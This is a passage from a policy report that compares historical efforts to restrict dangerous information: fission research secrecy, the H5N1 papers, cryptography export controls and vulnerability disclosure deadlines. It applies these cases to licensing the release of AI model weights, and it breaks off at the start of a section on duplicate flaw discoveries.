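Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons, drawn partly from the group's later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. The request seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia, and the Paris group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. The group worried that if somebody else published first, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. It also thought that private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly reported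 that the group in Washington had already announced the same discovery, so the discovery seemed to be public already.

On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

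### The physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to. When Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral who was present suggested that the physicists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Then in June two Berkeley physicists published their observation of the first step in this process, without seeing its connection to fission. Voluntary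 restraint depends on authors recognising that their own results are dangerous.

Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, win support for a review committee. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account (Smyth, 1945), journal editors sent papers they had doubts about to Breit, who usually circulated them to a handful of physicists and then told the editors whether to print them. No law required any of this. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to APS News (2024), two papers on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 but did not appear until after the war. US officials later tried a similar voluntary review for cryptography.

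Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. Circumstances had changed since Szilard's first attempt. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed the agreement of editors in only one country. Most American physicists soon moved into war work, so there were hardly any papers left to censor.

### The graphite measurement

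The most famous withheld result concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient candidate, since the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually persuaded Fermi to keep it secret.

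In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Germany. Their figure for how readily a carbon nucleus absorbs neutrons was 7.5 millibarns, while Fermi and Anderson had found 3.0. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart thinks publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, also treats Bothe's result as the error that made Germany dependent on heavy water.

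Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They translated 13 German documents, most of them wartime reports, and recalculated the measurements. They argue that Germany gave up on graphite mainly because the graphite it could make was too impure. It contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any that Fermi tested. Bothe overlooked the boron, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found it within months. In a February 1942 review, the German army took the boron into account and still rejected graphite, because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

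The Americans overcame the same problem with an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke.

The American measurement was also less reliable than it seemed. Fermi's figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the correct value for pure carbon, which Park and colleagues put at about 3.15, but his graphite was not pure, and they think experimental errors brought him so close. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg had predicted exactly 3.0 in 1939, so if German physicists had read Fermi's figure in 1940, they would have had good reason to suspect Bothe's sample. They might have looked for cleaner carbon sooner, but they would still have needed the coke. The secrecy probably caused Germany some delay and confusion, but it is unlikely to be the reason Germany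 never had a working reactor.

### What outsiders inferred from the silence

Withholding research can itself signal a discovery. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union start building an atomic bomb.

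Flerov was well placed to notice because he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, a finding that would normally have drawn replies from abroad. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's scientific director, later recalled that the complete lack of American response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets. (The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes the remark from a book by Herbert York.) The censorship was also public. *Time* magazine reported that two national scientific bodies had announced it, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

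When a whole field stops publishing, an expert can notice the gap and infer that others take the idea seriously, though not how to carry it out. Withholding only selected papers, like Szilard's, is harder to detect, but it requires someone to judge each paper correctly, and the Berkeley physicists had shown how easy it is to misjudge one.

It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after June 1941, before Flerov wrote his letter. According to an archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, both intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists led Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

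### Plants and materials

The need for scarce materials and large plants did more than secrecy to limit who could build an atomic bomb. The relevant knowledge was spread across several discoveries and several countries. By February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. That spring, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a country could separate enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb.

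Acting on these ideas required industrial capacity. By November 1941 the US government had approved 16 uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, and none of them could have produced a weapon. The first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, needed about 250 tons of low-boron graphite. According to Park and colleagues, the physicists obtained the highest wartime priority for it, and within a week the War Production Board had taken over the capacity of National Carbon, a leading manufacturer.

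The Chicago reactor proved only that a chain reaction works. A bomb required separated uranium-235, or plutonium from much larger reactors. *An Early History of Heavy Water* judges that wartime Germany could not have separated isotopes on the American scale. Even with spies and good physicists, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, about eight years after it learned of the Western work. When people compare AI with nuclear nonproliferation, Toner finds that AI lacks a physical barrier like the need for these materials.

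### Two papers on bird flu

A virologist does not need industrial plants like those used to enrich uranium. The H5N1 influenza virus circulates in birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year two US-funded groups reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

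The result was already public by then. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that Fouchier had announced it at an influenza conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice, to review both papers. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. It worried mainly about deliberate misuse, but also about accidents in laboratories that tried to replicate the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research, although Breit's committee had told journals what not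 to print about 70 years earlier.

Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. The board wanted to warn them without publishing instructions for making such a virus, so only people with a legitimate need would get the details.

The journals held off publishing. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary moratorium on experiments of this kind, originally for 60 days. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, praised them for acting responsibly. But CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier acknowledged the organisers had also worried that governments might stop the research.

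### No way to share the details

The board's plan required a system for sharing the details with only some people, and no such system existed. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, and an agency would have had to run the system across borders. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

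Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva that February. They favoured a longer moratorium and called for both papers to be published in full later. Paul Keim, the board's chair, told CIDRAP that he welcomed the longer moratorium but was disappointed that the group had opposed redacted versions.

International politics made redaction even harder. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), WHO members had adopted a framework in 2011 for sharing dangerous flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Health officials in countries where H5N1 circulates could reasonably ask why they should not see the results. The board came to fear that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information.

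### The board changes its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They expected the findings to help officials monitor H5N1 in animals, assess the risk of new strains and choose strains for vaccines. They also thought international cooperation on pandemics was essential and depended on the free exchange of information.

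The minority thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone cause harm, since the virus it described appeared to be as dangerous as its natural parent strain. They also doubted the benefits. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so looking for these particular mutations could distract from others that mattered more. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

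Berns suggests that the board reversed itself partly because redaction had proved unworkable, but the members evidently still cared how dangerous each paper was. The lack of a sharing system affected both papers equally, yet six members opposed publishing Fouchier's and nobody opposed publishing Kawaoka's, which used less virulent strains. Even the majority wanted Fouchier's paper to omit any information that would allow someone to make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air.

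*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June. The moratorium lasted a year instead of 60 days. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, Kawaoka argued in WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) that the risk already existed in nature and that stopping the research put people in danger. Scientists with US funding still had to wait for the government to finish its rules.

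### From publication to funding

The board had concluded that officials should identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for a journal. US policy moved toward earlier review. A policy issued the day before the board's reversal required review of federally funded work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents, and more rules or guidance followed in 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. An executive order that month called for the policy to be replaced and suspended federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

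The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could seriously damage society. When such an outcome is only possible, an independent panel must review the project before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

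The policy leaves most decisions about publication to the journals, suggesting only that editors could consider a stricter review for risky manuscripts. In effect, the government stopped trying to control when results come out and began to control whether its money funds the work. That avoids having to recall details that several people already know, but a US funding rule does not stop a laboratory abroad that has other sponsors. The policy doesn't yet cover privately funded work in the United States either, though the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that officials would look into further rules for it. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

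The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are too broad. Its chief strategy officer argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

### Comparing the two attempts

Weart finds that in early 1939 only the groups at Columbia and in Paris were looking for the neutrons released by fission, but both believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question. A pact between the two might have delayed the news by months, but neither knew that, and fear of unknown rivals was one reason the French published. With H5N1, two groups had reached similar results with well-known techniques, and the board expected other laboratories to try such experiments too. Nobody estimated how long that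 would take, which left the length of any delay from redaction unknown.

The biosecurity board needed cooperation from more parties than Breit, who had relied on a few journal editors and authors who feared the same enemy. It depended on two journals, two research teams, a US agency to run the sharing system and the goodwill of other governments. The Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work, which fell under Dutch law. Flu experts also disagreed about whether to withhold the details, and many thought that doing so would make people less safe.

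Keeping the uranium research secret hid the results but revealed that there was something to hide. In the flu case, the result was public from the start, so redaction could protect only the method. Health officials still got the warning, but other virologists also learned that the experiment could succeed, much as other AI companies learned from the release of o1 that reasoning models were worth the money.

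Breit's committee passed sensitive papers to a limited number of physicists working in the field, the kind of controlled sharing that the biosecurity board could not arrange. Even so, the US government spent little on uranium during the first year and a half of censorship. The secrecy may also have misled French physicists who had escaped to Britain. They were committed to heavy water, and Weart thinks the American carbon figure could have changed their minds. In 2012 the bird flu details stayed out of print for about five months after the board's first vote. During that time the laboratories that monitor flu had no established way to get them, even though their work was the main argument for the research.

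## Cryptography from secrecy to open publication

The bird flu delay lasted months, but the US government spent more than twenty years trying to slow the public spread of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects banks and private citizens, but it also stops intelligence agencies from reading what foreign governments and criminals send. Officials pressured researchers, asked to see papers before publication and limited exports. In 2000 they lifted most of the export limits.

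### One idea, discovered twice

With an ordinary cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person a published key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. Strangers can therefore write to each other privately over an open network. The owner can also use the private key to sign documents, and anyone can check the signature.

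In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ wrote two papers on the possibility of public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks then devised essentially the method now called RSA, four years before its American inventors, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics website. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA in 1977. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By then RSA was in use around the world. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the same discovery.

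GCHQ's lead on RSA lasted only about four years, even though the Americans, unlike the AI companies that followed o1, did not know that anyone had solved the problem. GCHQ also made little use of the lead. The British were trying to secure a military, and Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* notes that they did not see their invention as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures. Academics thinking about business and personal messages found both uses.

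### Pressure on researchers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material. It regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in *Stanford* magazine. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which areas of research he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have revealed what the NSA considered important.

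In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering association that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing articles on cryptology might break the laws on arms trafficking and atomic secrets. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer concluded that this was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend them if the government prosecuted, but that it could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. He also advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on a doctoral student than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks, and nobody intervened. *Scientific American* had already described RSA in August,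 and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, went to California to find out why academics cared about encryption. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed. Inman still worried that foreign governments would adopt the new methods. He seems to have first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over matters affecting academic freedom. In 1979 Inman warned publicly that "unrestrained public discussion" of cryptology would seriously damage signals intelligence, as quoted on an MIT CSAIL slide.

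Inman then organised a voluntary system in which authors sent their papers to the NSA before publication. It resembled Breit's wartime committee. It lasted about a decade, until, in his words, it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Unlike Breit's authors, the cryptographers had a growing commercial market. They could also spread their results in other ways. Hellman remarked that researchers who could not publish would give 100 talks first.

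The NSA had more influence over research money and technical standards. It reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Grant reviewers can miss a danger that becomes obvious later, as the Berkeley physicists did when they published a step towards plutonium. When Adleman applied to the foundation in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. He feared it would then classify his results, and the foundation eventually funded him.

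The NSA had more success influencing standards. In the 1970s it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks and businesses later used widely. They compromised on 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key is 256 times harder to guess than a 48-bit key and 256 times easier than a 64-bit one. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the NSA had weakened the standard, but documents released later contradict him. He now says the agency wanted encryption that would protect people and companies from everyone except a country determined to break it.

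### Limits on key length

US law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what Americans bought.

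In the early 1990s the State Department generally allowed exports of encryption with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that could try them all in an hour would need seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

From 1996 the administration offered to relax the limits for products with key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Privacy groups and businesses objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the spare keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the rules loosened in stages:

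| Date | What US companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before October 1996 | 40-bit keys, with some exceptions for banks and foreign subsidiaries |
| October 1996 | 56-bit keys if the maker promised key recovery within two years; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys after one review, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Any length after a review, to non-government users outside seven countries accused of supporting terrorism |

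By the time the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit keys, those keys were no longer strong. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

### Code as speech

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so anyone overseas could buy a copy and scan or type in the code.

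Philip Karn, an engineer, went to court after the State Department let a book of encryption code leave the country but refused a licence for a diskette containing the same code. A federal court in Washington, D.C. sided with the government, saying it was regulating what the diskette could do and not the ideas on it. Karn also argued that the algorithms were already widely available abroad, but the judge called this a foreign policy dispute and refused to consider it.

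Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. US courts rarely accept prior restraints under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him two to one. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, even though a computer can also run it.

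The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A licensing system for speech can survive if it meets three conditions:

1. Any restraint lasts only for a specified period.
2. A court can review the decision quickly.
3. The censor has to go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The encryption rules met none of these requirements. Disputes between agencies and internal appeals had no firm deadlines, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard the panel called "little better than no constraint at all". The dissenting judge argued that most people use encryption code to protect their messages, not to express anything, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

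The ruling stopped being precedent that September, when the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. After the government issued its new rules, the court sent the case back to the three judges, and the Commerce Department told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had sued over export rules that restricted programs he wanted to put on his website. The trial judge found source code "inherently functional" and ruled against him. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should also consider what the code can do. National security might justify a restriction if the government showed that the harms were real and that the restriction would reduce them directly and materially. The judges sent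 the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met this test.

### Foreign products

During the court cases about speech, companies were also complaining about sales. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms with longer keys than DES. Britain led with 139 products, followed by Germany with 104.

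Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) recall in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* that the export debate prompted the 1999 survey. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it. A count of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that US software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested. Hoffman and colleagues, however, judged the average foreign product comparable in quality to the average American one.

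*The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that Americans had no monopoly on the mathematics of encryption. The U.S. Department of Commerce acknowledged that the number of capable countries was growing but replied that most of them shared American security interests. It added that a small group of leading companies supplied much of the world's encryption, so controls on them could still be very effective.

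Both arguments have merit because they concern different users. Anyone who specifically wanted strong encryption could get it from a foreign company or download PGP, so the controls, in Commey's terms, did little to slow sophisticated adversaries. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the export limits had more effect on them.

### What the delay bought, and what it cost

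How much intelligence the controls saved remains secret. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared because foreign users adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected. He explained that there was "a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that let agencies read their messages. If both are right, the NSA would have kept much of its access even without export limits. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency had more success influencing standards, because vendors hesitated to use ciphers that the government had not standardised.

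The costs to American companies are easier to see. Brokat, a German company, broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market, according to a report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues reprint. The advisers also found that key recovery had hurt the reputation of American products, because foreign competitors told customers that every American product had a back door for the US government. According to the government's own 1996 study, the controls may also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general software.

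In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, judged that wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. But it recommended gradually relaxing export controls instead of abolishing them, which is roughly what the government did. By 1999 a House bill to lift controls on most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the chamber.

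Inman has since changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that today he would ask how quickly strong encryption could reach companies as well as the government. As an example of the harm poor commercial security can do, he pointed to the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The old limits caused harm long after they ended. To comply with them in the 1990s, websites and browsers supported an "export-grade" mode with deliberately weak keys, which for RSA meant 512 bits. (Public keys must be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection, so this number is not comparable with the 40 or 56 bits above.) Much software still contained the weak mode fifteen years after the government stopped requiring it.

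In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit key, which a flawed browser accepts even though it didn't request one. The attacker can then work out the private key and read or change the traffic between them. The researchers broke such a key in about seven hours using roughly $100 of rented computing. The NSA's own public website was vulnerable.

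Logjam, which researchers published that May, used a similar trick against the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so after about a week of computation on that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. In the 1990s officials had expected weak keys to expose mainly foreigners, and mainly to the NSA, but by 2015 keys this weak exposed Americans as well as foreigners to anyone with modest resources.

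### Are model weights speech?

The United States has not settled whether the protection that Bernstein and Junger sought for source code extends to AI models. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

A government that wants to control release dates would be sensible to build safeguards into its licensing system. If a court later decided that weights are speech, it could strike down a system without them entirely, perhaps just when officials were using it to hold back a dangerous model. *Freedman* indicates what the safeguards would be, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends similar ones for AI licences: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a court and a burden of proof on the government. Deadlines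 would be useful even if weights are not speech, because the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities is only four to seven months and a year-long review would outlast its purpose. A fixed end date for each delay might also help in court, although the time limit in *Freedman* concerned the short wait for a judge, not a planned delay of several months.

Current practice in the United States falls short of this. In October 2026 the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argued that the executive branch can penalise AI companies without set thresholds, a clearly responsible agency or published reasons. The Ninth Circuit panel had objected to similar discretion in the encryption rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes one result, a June 2026 export order that led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers.

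Lawyers disagree about whether weights resemble source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they do not, because people use source code to express ideas to each other while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that the First Amendment should not protect weights. A test from the encryption debate supports the same conclusion. As *Encryption Source Code* (2000) explains, the lawyer Lee Tien proposed that an act is speech if it is meant to make a hearer understand something through the conventional meaning of what is said. A cryptographer can learn how a cipher works by reading a colleague's program, but no single number in a model's weights has a conventional meaning, and a person who reads a million of them learns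 almost nothing.

The other side starts from what the model produces. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be pure speech, which would subject restrictions to the strictest review. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases protection for a model's answers on the public's right to receive information and on the developer's editorial choices about training data and guardrails. Salib disputes the second point because a chatbot can voice countless opinions that neither its makers nor its users hold. He argues that the answers are nobody's protected speech, but that the model gets weaker protection as a tool that helps people speak and listen, like a loudspeaker.

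A licence that depended on a model's political opinions would be hard to defend under any of these theories, but a rule triggered by a measured ability to break into computers would be much easier to defend because it targets what the model can do.

### Where the comparison with encryption holds

Encryption programs spread much as published weights do, since nobody can recall the copies and US rules do not bind foreign developers. But weights are much harder to reproduce. A competent programmer could write a working program from a published description of RSA, so the government would have had to suppress an idea. A rival with a published description of an AI model would still have to pay to train one. Weights are also too large to print in a book, since a model with 500 billion of them would fill 500 million pages at a thousand numbers to a page. A restriction on weights could therefore hold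 back less wealthy developers for a time, which a restriction on encryption code could not.

A model that can find and exploit software flaws might let someone break into a hospital's computers. Strong encryption did not do that by itself, though it made intelligence harder for the government to gather. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit required the government to show a real harm, which would be easier to do for such a model than for encryption.

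The government would also have to show that its rule reduces that harm directly and materially. The availability of substitutes could decide the case, because a court that followed the Sixth Circuit would have to examine how long attackers would need to get the capability elsewhere. The judge in Karn's case left that question to the President.

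## Disclosure deadlines for software flaws

People who find software flaws have controlled the release of dangerous information for decades, mostly without a licensing office or a court. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the program. The researcher publishes the technical details after the vendor ships a patch, and users install the patch over the following weeks or months. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day while no patch exists and an N-day once one does. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it on the systems that need it.

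A researcher could instead publish immediately, which warns users and embarrasses the vendor but also tells attackers about a flaw nobody can patch yet. Or the researcher could stay silent until the vendor is ready. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that the company's researchers did this for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. Meanwhile, the researchers saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws.

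Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. Under the rule it used from 2021, if a vendor shipped a patch on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77, giving users 30 days to install it. If a vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero usually published anyway. Google (2015) cited similar policies at Yahoo (90 days) and the Zero Day Initiative (120 days).

By July 2025, Project Zero had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws that were either fixed or newly reported, and had published only 95 without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how much vendors would have improved anyway. Some vendors also prioritized Project Zero's reports over those without a deadline. The team rarely made exceptions, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and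 Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

### Why the best deadline lies in between

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing this deadline, decides when to release a patch. The best deadline in this model usually lies between immediate publication and indefinite secrecy.

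A software vendor may be slow to patch a flaw because its customers suffer most of the harm from the delay. Suppose each week of delay saves the vendor $50,000 in programmers' time and costs its customers $200,000 in expected attacks. If the vendor bears a fifth of that loss through its reputation and sales, delay costs it only $40,000 a week, so it waits. Suppose also that publishing the flaw at a deadline would raise the customers' losses to $2 million a week. The vendor's share would then be $400,000 a week, which gives it a strong reason to finish the patch before the deadline. But if the deadline is too short for the vendor to meet, customers lose $2 million a week from publication until the patch arrives.

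Arora and colleagues also found that giving a vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

### Rescorla's doubts

Some years earlier, Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and disclosing flaws does any good in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He assumed that the patch and a description of the flaw are released together, and compared this with the researcher telling nobody.

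Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after disclosure, and C_priv the harm attackers do while only they know about the flaw. Let p be the probability that an attacker finds the flaw if the researcher stays silent. Disclosure causes C_pub for certain. Silence causes C_priv + C_pub, but only with probability p. Disclosure therefore reduces harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p has to be above 80%.

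Rescorla then searched a database of published flaws for signs that researchers were using up the supply. If they were, each remaining flaw would be more likely to be found next. He found only weak evidence of this and could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, keeping flaws secret would postpone the harm. With a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by attackers would have to be about 12% more harmful than disclosure to justify disclosing now, or about 52% more harmful with a rate of 12%.

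Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor. He also left out the pressure that publication puts on vendors because he knew of no good evidence for it. Arora and colleagues built their model on that pressure, and Project Zero's later record gives their model some support. Rescorla's formula is still useful because it shows that the case for disclosure depends on how often attackers find the same flaws and how much damage they do before users install a patch.

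### How often two people find the same flaw

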